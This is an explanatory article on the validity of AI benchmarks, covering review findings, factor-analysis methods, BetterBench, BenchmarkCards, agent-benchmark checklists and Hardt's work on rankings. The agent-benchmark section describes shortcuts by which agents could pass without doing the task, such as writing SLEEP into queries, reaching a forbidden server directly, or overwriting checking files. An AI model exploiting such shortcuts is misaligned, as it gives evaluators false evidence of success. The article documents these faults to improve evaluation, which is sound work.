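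The reviewers also disagreed quite often. Two of them independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their average kappa was 0.524, which on a yes-or-no question would mean giving the same answer for about 76 per cent of papers. Random mistakes tend to push percentages towards the middle, so they are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16.0 per cent for statistics. The figure for contested definitions is less secure, because whether a definition is contested is a matter of opinion.

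*The Benchmark Trap* goes too far when it concludes from the review that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The reviewers assessed what papers reported, and a benchmark can be sound even if its makers never argued that it was. Bean and colleagues did not check whether benchmarks that follow their advice predict real performance better than those that ignore it. Evidence that they do would be the most persuasive reason to validate first.

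### Is there time to validate?

Following eight recommendations takes time, and models can outgrow a benchmark within a year or two. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers who already think about their assumptions should not find it hard to write them down. They add that nobody has to hire a social scientist, although it is probably a good idea when the stakes are high. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to meet every recommendation, but they ask makers to publish the completed checklist with a reason for each item they skipped. They also note that a small, carefully sampled dataset can be more valid than a large one and cost less to run.

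Some checks are quick. Caban cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks. Testing such an agent before release would have exposed the fault.

Caban also argues that small faults compound quickly in these benchmarks, because scores depend on a chain of steps. Someone creates the tasks, a model often plays the user, and a judge grades the result. If the three steps keep 70, 80 and 75 per cent of the valid signal, only 42 per cent is left (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and it is hard to use as anything more because he could not quantify the judging step for any of the benchmarks he examined.

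Other kinds of evidence cannot be gathered before release. Researchers need people to use a model to find out whether benchmark scores predict how well it works for them. Hardly any benchmark could meet a standard that required every kind of evidence first. It is more reasonable to ask makers to define the construct, check the items and compare the benchmark with existing ones before release, then study how well its scores predict this afterwards. The definition should also outlast the items, so that when models master one set of problems, the makers can write harder ones to fit it.

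### Estimating validity from scores

Researchers can get some evidence of convergent and discriminant validity from the scores themselves. Psychologists use a technique called factor analysis to look for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores on some tasks rise and fall together. Its basic equation is

x = Lf + e

where x is a model's scores on all the tasks and f is its hidden abilities. L is a table of weights that describes how strongly each task depends on each ability. The error term, e, covers anything peculiar to a single task, such as a confusing answer format.

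Larger language models do better on almost everything, so factor analysis may find a "general ability" that is really just size, a problem that doesn't arise with human test takers. Ryan Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, addresses this problem in his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles involving, for example, logic, sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

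His "structured capabilities model" works in three steps:

1. Correct each score for guessing and stretch the scale near the top. Leaving out two constants, a score b becomes b′ = log[(b − c)/(1 − b)], where c is the score from pure guessing. On a task with two possible answers, c is 0.5, so a score of 0.75 becomes 0, 0.95 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 3.9.
2. Let each hidden ability depend partly on the model's size: f = w log n + ε. Here n is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), w is the effect of size on each ability, and ε is whatever size does not explain.
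3. Let the adjusted scores depend on these abilities, as in ordinary factor analysis: b′ = Lf + e.

A computer then finds the weights that best reproduce the real pattern of scores. Tasks that supposedly measure the same ability should have large weights on the same factor, and a task that measures something else should have a smaller weight on that factor.

An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, accounting for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. The new method found two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent, and a smaller one with 14 per cent. The smallest factor mattered most for tasks with many steps and was strong mainly in the largest models. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artefact of model size.

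His other results cast doubt on that explanation. He also ran a version that stretched the scores but ignored size, and it found almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the stretching, not the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something other than size still makes models that are good at one task good at others.

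Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task he had left out. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the main rival method and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. The advantage over the rival was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of it came from one of the 19 tasks. Both methods beat size alone on every task, so the pattern of scores does seem to contain useful information.

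The number of models may also make the evidence look stronger than it is. An earlier study of the same leaderboard, by Ilić and Gignac, removed redundant models, which cut the sample from 3,862 to 591. Kearns kept all 4,395 models with complete results. If many of them are slight variations on one another, they provide fewer than 4,395 independent pieces of evidence.

A new benchmark rarely has scores from hundreds of models. An earlier factor analysis with only 29 models fitted its data poorly, which the paper attributed to the small sample. Benchmark makers will therefore usually have to wait until after release for this kind of evidence.

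### Do human abilities carry over to models?

Factor analysis can find groups of related tasks, but someone still has to name them. Psychologists can draw on theories of human ability to do this. One of the best supported, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, groups narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, under broad abilities, such as reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes that benchmark makers start from a theory like this.

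A "nomological network" is Cronbach and Meehl's term for a web of expected relationships that gives a concept its meaning. For example, people who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, while emotional intelligence should be largely unrelated to reasoning ability. Benchmark makers would draw up the network first and then build a test for each narrow task. They would combine the results into a reasoning score and check whether it relates to other scores as expected.

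Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the scores. This is hard to show for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as addition. Messick's view ties validity to the conclusions people draw from scores, and Freiesleben thinks it gives benchmark makers too little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

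Abilities may not relate to one another in models as they do in people. When Ilić and Gignac tried to sort leaderboard tasks into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, they could not get an acceptable fit. Kearns thinks imposing human theories on models from the top down is misguided. Wallach and colleagues also warn against simply giving models tests designed for people, and contamination is one reason for caution.

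Freiesleben accepts that the right network for models may differ from the human one. He would still start with the human one, because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever a benchmark's makers intend. Some studies suggest that language models can be strong at reasoning but weak at working memory, so someone who hears only that a model reasons well could easily overestimate its memory.

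Both sides would let the data correct the theory, but it is hard to know when to do so. If the expected relationships do not appear, the benchmark may be bad, or the theory may not apply to models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is a sensible starting point, but always blaming the benchmark could protect any theory from criticism. Two teams could help by building separate tests of the same narrow task. If their scores agree closely, it becomes harder to blame the tests.

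AI researchers can check far more of the expected relationships than psychologists usually can, because it is much easier to run many benchmarks on the same model than to get the same people to sit many tests.

The blog post *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) argues that most published measures in psychology lack proper validation, and that it is still unclear what a measure must do to count as valid. If so, psychologists have not consistently applied Cronbach and Meehl's ideas despite knowing them for more than sixty years, and AI researchers may need more than a good theory of measurement to do better.

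## The case for documentation and quality checks

Some evidence of validity requires specialists, and some exists only after people have used a benchmark for a while. Researchers who put documentation first would start instead with work that any careful team can do before release. In their view, many benchmarks fail through simple omissions, such as a missing script, an unreported margin of error or no contact for reporting mistakes. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) argue in the policy brief *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* that many of these omissions are easy to fix, even in benchmarks already in use. Once makers have fixed them, outsiders can rerun the test, inspect the results and find deeper faults the makers overlooked.

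### BetterBench

The brief summarises *BetterBench* (2024), in which the same team, based mainly at Stanford University, carried out the first broad audit of AI benchmarks. They began by reading advice on benchmarking from AI and other fields, including transistor design, environmental science and bioinformatics. They also interviewed more than 20 people who build, use or study models or benchmarks, or make policy about them.

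The team made a piece of advice a criterion only if benchmark makers could follow it themselves, outsiders could check it, and the authors and interviewees agreed it was good practice. Stating a licence met all three conditions, but choosing between a broad and a narrow test did not, because the right choice depends on context. The team listed construct validity among the open problems that makers cannot fully solve on their own.

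This process produced 46 criteria. A benchmark earns 15 points for each criterion it fully meets, 10 for each it partly meets, 5 if its makers acknowledge the issue but don't address it, and 0 if they ignore it. For example, a script that reproduces all the results in the benchmark's paper earns 15 points, one that reproduces some of them earns 10, and mentioning the problem earns 5.

The team scored 24 benchmarks. Sixteen were for foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses, and eight were for other systems, such as programs that play games or classify medical images. At least two authors read each benchmark's paper, website and code, and then agreed on its scores.

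| Stage | Example of a criterion | Mean score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The makers define the ability they are testing | 10.8 |
| Implementation | A script reproduces the published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | The makers describe the benchmark's limitations | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Users can find a contact person | 9.6 |

Reuel and colleagues consider a mean score of 10 reasonably good, and the mean for implementation is well below that. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for replicating the original results, and four had a script that replicated only some of them. Fourteen reported neither repeated runs of the same model nor any other measure of uncertainty.

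Shared code collections can take over some of this work. For example, Inspect Evals, a collection hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute, has its own checklist and review criteria, and its *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* guides people who add benchmarks.

MMLU had the lowest overall score of the 24 benchmarks, 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. The companies that launched GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. But a benchmark can score well and still be misused. Companies cite GPQA Diamond, which is part of GPQA, for something other than its original purpose.

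The mean design score of 10.8 is easy to misread because makers earn points on many of the criteria by describing a choice, whether or not they chose well. A benchmark gets full marks for defining the ability it tests even if the definition is poor, and full marks for expertise if one co-author has a background in the subject.

Benchmarks that scored well on design also tended to score well (a correlation of 0.69) on usability, which combines the other three stages. An untidy code repository may therefore be a warning sign that the benchmark itself is poorly designed. But part of the correlation could arise because the same reviewers gave both scores after reading the same material, and because makers who write a lot about their benchmark gain points on both.

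The versions of the audit differ slightly. Reuel and colleagues count 40 practices and 25 benchmarks in the published abstract, but 46 and 24 in the preprint. The preprint's checklist for developers already had only 40 items, and the brief's figures for each stage add up to 47. The main findings are the same in both abstracts, but anyone who quotes a BetterBench score should say which version it comes from.

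The project also runs what it calls a living database on the BetterBench site, where visitors can filter benchmarks by topic or rating and see their scores on each criterion. In September 2026, however, the home page still had an invitation to meet the team at a December 2024 conference and still showed the preprint's totals. The database may be more up to date than the home page, but visitors would have trouble telling.

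### From datasheets to BenchmarkCards

BetterBench grades what benchmark makers have published, while templates help them decide what to publish. AI researchers have used such templates for years. Datasheets for datasets record who collected a dataset, how and why. Model cards record what a model is for and how well it performs. A datasheet can describe a benchmark's items, but it has no section for the formula that turns answers into a score, or for an explanation of what a score of 70 means.

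*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) presents a template that also covers these things. A card describes the benchmark's purpose and users, its data, its scoring, the risks it targets, and legal matters such as consent and licensing. It also has a field for uses that would misrepresent the benchmark. Evaluation Cards are related and more recent.

Sokol and colleagues illustrate the template with two benchmarks that people might confuse. BBQ uses questions designed to elicit social stereotypes from a model. RealToxicityPrompts gives a model the beginning of a text and measures how offensive the continuation is. A social media company worried about offensive posts could tell from the cards that it needs RealToxicityPrompts, while a researcher checking a question-answering system for bias would choose BBQ.

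The card for RealToxicityPrompts also shows how a completed form can expose a problem with validation. It lists Perspective API, an automated classifier that rates how toxic a text is, under both annotation and validation. The card therefore offers no independent evidence that the classifier's ratings match human judgement. The benchmark's makers may have gathered such evidence, in which case the card needs correcting, but either way readers can see that they should ask for it.

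There is little evidence yet that cards help people choose benchmarks. Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten benchmark users, eight of them PhD students or postdoctoral researchers. Most liked the example card, and more than half asked for additions such as a sample question and a comparison with similar benchmarks. The researchers did not test whether people with cards chose more suitable benchmarks than people without them.

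The team also tried to save makers the trouble of writing cards. They had GPT-4o mini draft 100 cards from benchmark papers and asked the papers' authors to check them. Of the 25 who replied, only ten said their card was correct or needed minor changes. Others corrected the dataset size or the description of the method, or pointed out risks that did not apply. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but makers should still check the drafts, because a plausible error is harder to notice than a blank line.

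### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI agents offer more opportunities for mistakes, because an agent uses tools in a simulated environment and can finish a task in ways nobody foresaw. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for these benchmarks. They based it on a study of 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience building benchmarks.

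The checklist rests on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Outcome validity means that the benchmark records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), the checklist has 10 items on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. The paper also describes software that searches records of agents' runs for some of the faults the checklist covers.

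An agent that did nothing could pass 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks in a benchmark called τ-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent. The benchmark's makers had included some impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which an agent should refuse. They counted a refusal as successful if the booking records stayed the same, so the do-nothing agent passed all of these tasks. BetterBench asks makers to report how well random guessing does on their test. If τ-bench's makers had run a similar check with a do-nothing agent, they would probably have noticed the fault before release.

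Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. Several of them had built CVE-Bench, so experience alone had not prevented mistakes. In one type of attack, the agent inserts a command into a database query so that the database pauses if a guess about its contents is right. A delayed reply then suggests that the guess was correct. CVE-Bench detected this attack by looking for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log. But the command can appear in the log even if the database never runs it, so agents could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query. This flaw inflated agents' success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

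In trial runs, agents also kept succeeding at another attack, which made the team suspicious. The agents could contact a supposedly forbidden server directly, without exploiting the website to reach it. After the team closed this shortcut, success rates fell by 10 per cent.

Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Changes to those websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, which lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points. The UIUC Kang Lab, which runs the checklist's website, advises benchmark makers to use frozen copies of websites where possible.

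Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The ten were not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for agent benchmarks in general. Some of the faults only make inflated scores possible. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, an agent could overwrite the files that check its answers and score 100 per cent without solving anything, but that does not mean any agent in the published results did so.

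The audit supports the idea that openness helps people find deeper faults. Zhu and colleagues chose only open-source benchmarks and confirmed suspected faults with experiments. Nobody could have found the problem with the SLEEP command from a headline score or a well-written card.

### Publishing the result for every item

Even with the code, outsiders may not know which questions models got wrong. Every run produces that information, but evaluators usually publish only the average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes making publication of item-level data the norm wherever it is legal and ethical. For each item, evaluators would release the content, the exact input and settings, the model's response and its score. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models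 to over 160,000 items.

Two simple statistics from educational testing help to find bad items in such data:

p = average score on the item ÷ maximum score

r = correlation between models' scores on the item and their total scores on all the other items

An item with a high p is easy, and one with a high r separates strong models from weak ones. If r is close to zero or negative, models that do well on the rest of the test do no better than other models on this item, or do worse. The answer key may be wrong or the question ambiguous. The question may also be a good one that tests a different skill, so a low r is a reason to read the item, not to delete it automatically.

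The researchers calculated these statistics for 66 older models on 567 MMLU items. One item had an r of 0.84, while others had an r near or below zero. They also tested 72 newer models on 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, which its makers designed as a harder and cleaner version. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of items with a low r, but the comparison is less certain because the models were different. Many of its items were already very easy for the newer models.

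Item-level data can also reveal that a benchmark measures the wrong thing. One task in the bAbI set is meant to test simple deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers used factor analysis to group items on which the same models tended to succeed. If the task measured only deduction, the groups should not depend on which animal is the answer. But all 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Apparently some models tend to give certain animals as answers, which gets them many of the items with those answers right without any deduction. The analysis does not show how much of a model's score comes from this tendency.

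The obvious danger is that published items end up in training data. The proposal argues that a public list of items would help developers filter them out and help outsiders investigate suspected contamination. Filtering depends on the developers' goodwill. Some benchmark makers put a unique marker string in their files so that developers can recognise and exclude them, but, as Reuel and colleagues point out, the makers cannot force anyone to do so.

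The proposal also allows for safeguards, such as holding some items back, giving access only to verified researchers, or waiting for a fixed period before release. As a further compromise, evaluators can publish only a table of scores, with one row for each model and one column for each item. This is enough to calculate p and r, and it doesn't reveal the questions. They would lose some of the benefit, since nobody could have explained the groups in bAbI without seeing the answers.

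The other common objection is the extra work. Evaluators already have the responses, so they do not need to run any model again, but someone has to convert, check and upload them. The proposal acknowledges that maintaining a shared collection also takes lasting effort from many groups.

### A completed record for the discharge letters

The hospital that wants faithful summaries of its discharge letters could combine these ideas in a one-page record. It might also consult MedCheck, a checklist for medical benchmarks from *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025). The details below are invented but consistent with the earlier example.

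| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Discharge-letter summaries, version 1.0, June 2026 |
| Contact | Clinical audit office; reports of errors welcome |
| Purpose | Comparing models that draft summaries for family doctors |
| Unsuitable uses | Judging medical advice, or summaries of letters from other wards or in other languages |
| Construct | A summary is faithful if the letter supports every statement in it |
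| Items | 200 letters, a random sample from the general medical wards, January to March 2026, without names or addresses |
| Running conditions | One prompt, printed in full in an appendix; temperature 0; three runs per letter; exact model versions in the results file |
| Scoring | A model judge checks each statement; one unsupported statement fails the summary; score = passes ÷ 200 |
| Check on the judge | Two clinicians graded 40 of model B's summaries and settled their disagreements. They passed 32 and failed 8. The judge passed 31 of the 32, and also 3 of the 8 |
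| Faithfulness | Model A: 95 per cent. Model B: 85 per cent (168, 170 and 172 passes in three runs; 95 per cent interval roughly 80 to 90) |
| Omissions | Important facts missing from 60 of model A's summaries and 20 of model B's |
| Trivial baseline | Copying out the first sentence of each letter: 100 per cent faithful, with important facts missing from all 200 |
| Item-level data | Public table of passes and failures; letters and summaries only for researchers who sign a privacy agreement |
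| Contamination | The letters have never been online; every file contains a marker string |
| Known limits | One hospital; short summaries pass too easily |

An outsider could learn from this page that the trivial baseline beats both models on faithfulness, so that score alone isn't enough to choose a model. A hospital that had never thought about brevity would discover the problem when it tried to fill in that line.

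In the check on the judge, it agreed with the clinicians on 36 of the 40 summaries (90 per cent), which gives a kappa of about 0.66 after correcting for chance. But the judge missed three of the eight unfaithful summaries. It passed 85 per cent of the 40, compared with the clinicians' 80 per cent, so Model B's published score is probably too high by about five percentage points. Forty summaries are too few for a precise correction, but a reader who saw only "85 per cent" would have no reason to suspect that the score might be too high.

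Most of the lines take a few minutes to write. The clinicians' grading takes longer and needs scarce expertise, but that line most helps readers judge whether to trust the score.

### Objections to scoring benchmarks by checklist

Benchmark makers can game a checklist by meeting the easiest items. In BetterBench's 40-item version, 26 items count towards usability, so fully meeting one more adds 15/26, or about 0.58 points, to the usability score. Suppose a benchmark has the average usability score of 8.7 but lacks a contact person, licence, list of required software, quick-start guide and marker string. Its makers could add all five in an afternoon and raise the score to 11.6, well above the level that counts as reasonably good, without improving any of its questions.

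Reuel and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. That is a good answer for a single benchmark, but not for someone who uses the scores to choose between two, because a benchmark improved only on the easy criteria can score higher than one with better questions. The incentive to game the scores would grow if regulators accepted only benchmarks above a certain score, which Reuel and colleagues suggest as a possible use.

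Benchmark makers may also rate their own work too generously without meaning to. To have a benchmark listed, they send BetterBench a completed checklist with about one sentence of justification for each item. When Reuel and colleagues applied the checklist to their own project, they answered "yes" to having a file of required software because they would include one at publication. Under their own scoring rules, a file that makers mention but do not provide earns only 5 of the 15 points.

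BetterBench also weights all its criteria equally, which is another weakness the team acknowledges. Comments in the code count as much as a description of the benchmark's limitations, although a hospital choosing a model needs the description far more. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) sorts BetterBench's questions by whether they help people decide whether to rely on a benchmark, help researchers replicate its results, or both. A single average mixes these purposes. The project already publishes the score for every criterion and lets users decide what matters to them, which may be the best remedy, since any other weights would be open to dispute too.

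The most serious objection is that BetterBench does not judge construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this. They explain that experts in each field would have to study each benchmark in depth, and they present their checklist only as a minimum. That is reasonable, but it means a high score does not establish that a benchmark is valid. Of the definitions that Bean and colleagues' reviewers found, they considered nearly half contested, and BetterBench can still give a contested definition 15 points.

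Some of the criteria are also hard to meet. Reuel and colleagues worry that strictly requiring the involvement of domain experts would favour well-connected institutions and discourage smaller teams from making benchmarks at all.

Counting reported faults could be a misleading way to test whether well-documented benchmarks have fewer deep faults. Outsiders find more mistakes in a benchmark when they have its code, items and results, so the best-documented benchmarks may look the worst. A fair comparison would give the same reviewers full access to well-documented and poorly documented benchmarks, including any material their makers had not published.

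## The case that benchmarks have worked without formal validation

Validating and documenting a benchmark before release makes more work for its makers. The most influential benchmarks in machine learning went through little of either, yet researchers made rapid progress with them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reduces the method to "one simple trick": split the data into a training set and a test set, let people do whatever they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set.

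In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director, Hardt writes of benchmarks, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." He accepts nearly all the criticisms of them, including that they narrow research goals, invite gaming, reproduce social biases and predict real-world performance badly. Researchers also broke the one rule they had from statistical theory, which was to lock the test set away so that nobody could tune a model to it, and instead put their test sets on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks.

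Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks mainly produce rankings. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another, but the model that does better on one dataset usually does better on others. Someone choosing between two designs needs to know only which ranks higher, and a fault that lowers all models' scores by about the same amount does not change that. If he is right, critics have to show that a benchmark's flaws favour some models over others, not just that it has flaws.

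### Rankings that survived a new test

The best evidence comes from ImageNet, which was central to image recognition research in the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set by repeating the original procedure. They took 10,000 new pictures from the same photo-sharing site and the same period, and gave crowdworkers the original instructions. They did much the same for CIFAR-10.

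Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, dropped from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent and stayed in 64th place. Some of the top models changed places. The original leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but their original scores were only 0.4 points apart.

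If years of tuning to a public test set had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most. They lost the least. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ImageNet results:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 on CIFAR-10). The researchers suspect the new pictures were slightly harder, because keeping only the easiest ones brought accuracies almost exactly back to their original levels.

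That experiment changed very little about the test, whereas *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) changed as much as possible. It matched ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 1,000 pictures per category, but used categories that ImageNet does not contain. Software picked pictures from the web by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no human checked the labels, so many were wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new data, giving each the same tuning budget so that they could not push the results towards the ranking they expected.

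The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracies were lower, at about 40 to 60 per cent instead of 57 to 85, but their improvements over AlexNet were nearly proportional to those on ImageNet (a correlation of 0.99). Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that researchers could have made the same progress with a very different dataset, and without clean labels.

The conclusion is a little too strong, because the nine designs became famous by doing well on ImageNet. A design that did badly on ImageNet but well on everything else would probably have fallen out of use years ago, leaving it out of the sample. The nine also span a decade of large improvements, which makes them easier to rank consistently than rival models released in the same month. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a benchmark needs careful construction to be a useful guide.

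### Why random label errors preserve the order

Some simple algebra shows how a ranking can survive a bad answer key. Suppose that every item has a yes-or-no answer and that the key is wrong on a fraction e of the items. A model with true accuracy a earns a point when it is right and the key is right, which has probability (1 − e)a. It also earns one when it is wrong and the key is wrong, because with only two options the two wrong answers match. That has probability e(1 − a). The expected score is the sum:

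(1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a

The more accurate model still has the higher expected score as long as the answer key is right more than half the time. If 6 per cent of the key's answers are wrong, models with true accuracies of 90 and 86 per cent have expected scores of 85.2 and 81.7 per cent, which are too low but rank the models correctly.

The errors do shrink the gap between the models from 4 points to 3.5, so an evaluator needs about 29 per cent more items to detect it as reliably (1/0.88²). They also limit a perfect model to a score of 94 per cent, so the benchmark stops separating strong models sooner than it would without them.

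Benchmark makers often try to reduce such errors by having several people label each item and taking the majority answer. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, argue that this wastes money if the aim is to find the better of two models. Suppose a team can afford 900 labels, and each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time. The team could label 900 items once, or label 300 items three times each, which makes the majority answer right 89.6 per cent of the time. A true gap of 5 points between the models would appear on average as 3.0 points with single labels and 4.0 points with majority answers. Majority voting makes the measured gap 1.32 times as large, but labelling three times as many items cuts its random variation by a factor of 1.73, so single labels are more likely to identify the better model.

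Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is best for any sufficiently large budget. They also check nearly five billion combinations of settings, including small budgets, and find no real exception. The proof covers only yes-or-no items and assumes that extra items cost little compared with labels. It does not apply when someone needs to know a model's actual accuracy. Even for rankings, Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample to check whether the annotators understand the task.

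### When the errors favour one model

The algebra assumes that mistakes in the answer key are independent of the model taking the test. Suppose the same two models take a test of 1,000 items, 60 of which have wrong answers in the key. With independent errors, the better model can expect 852 points and the weaker one 817. Now suppose the weaker model has trained on a leaked copy and reproduces all 60 wrong answers. If its true accuracy is still 86 per cent, it must be right on 860 of the other 940 items, so it scores 920. It would overtake the better model by reproducing just 27 of the 60.

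Labelling errors may distort comparisons between models even in ImageNet. According to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021), ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled pictures rose by just 6 per cent. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores on the original labels with their scores on new ones. The two scores rose together among the weaker half of the models, but the relationship weakened among the best. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did, so models this accurate can be marked wrong for correct answers.

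Rankings are therefore most trustworthy when the models differ a lot in ability and the answer key is more accurate than all of them. People who consult benchmarks today mostly want to compare the few best models, for which both conditions are least likely to hold.

### Generative models prepare differently for the test

Hardt does not claim that ImageNet's success will carry over to generative models. In the ImageNet era, competitors trained on the same data, whereas each language model developer uses its own enormous collection, often secret, and some collections resemble the test more than others. He compares this with an exam in which a weaker student has crammed harder.

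*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures the effect of training on the test task, which means using knowledge of a test during training, for example by adding many multiple-choice questions, without using the test's own items. Unlike contamination, this breaks no rules. Among the 56 language models compared, those trained after November 2023 outscored older ones trained with the same amount of computing by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of word problems.

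They then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on such tasks.

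Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from its multiple-choice format. When the researchers stopped listing the answer options and instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability, the lead nearly disappeared. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote both benchmarks as multiple-choice tests, which produced a lead of 11 to 12 points. The newer models had learned to take multiple-choice tests and did not necessarily have more knowledge.

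This distorts rankings as well as scores. Qwen 1.5 models looked far better than Pythia models, which did no better on the two tests than random guessing. After equal preparation, the two families performed about equally well for the amount of computing used to train them. Every model gets a bonus for preparation, but the bonus differs from model to model, and nobody outside the company that built the model knows how large it is. The models studied all date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 70 billion parameters, so the study cannot show how large the bonus is for the best current models.

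### Many tasks and open-ended answers

Benchmarks for generative models often combine many tasks into one ranking, and the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and a leaderboard sorts models by their average rank. A leads with ranks of 1, 1 and 2, against 2, 2 and 1 for B. Then two weak models are added, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4 while B's stay the same, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can also reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks. Averaging raw scores would avoid this, but it gives more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely.

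Open-ended answers bring back the problem of the biased key. Suppose a model judge passes a share s of good answers and a share f of bad ones. A model whose answers are good with probability a then has an expected score of

f + (s − f)a

A judge that makes mistakes still ranks models correctly if it passes faithful summaries more often than unfaithful ones and both rates are the same for every model. In the hospital's check, the judge passed 31 of 32 faithful summaries and 3 of 8 unfaithful ones. At those rates, a model that is faithful 80 per cent of the time scores 85 per cent, and one that is faithful 76 per cent of the time scores 83 per cent. But if the judge passes two thirds of the weaker model's unfaithful summaries and the other rates stay the same, the weaker model scores 90 per cent and ranks above the stronger one.

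Such leniency is a realistic worry, because model judges tend to favour their own output. Evaluators can use a sample of human verdicts to correct for this bias. But Hardt warns that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would. The hospital could therefore save at most half of its clinicians' grading time.

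Regularly replacing the items may not save the ranking either. In "dynamic" benchmarks, people keep collecting new items that current models get wrong. Hardt's group has proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Hardt and his colleagues propose to deal with cramming by training every model for the test before comparing them. They compare this to altitude training, which became normal for runners, rather than forbidden, after the 1968 Olympics in high-altitude Mexico City. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried the approach with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained each model separately on each benchmark's training data, then tested it on items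 that were not in that data.

Kendall's τ measures how consistent the rankings are. It is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76 per cent of model pairs. With it, τ rose to 0.76, or about 88 per cent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

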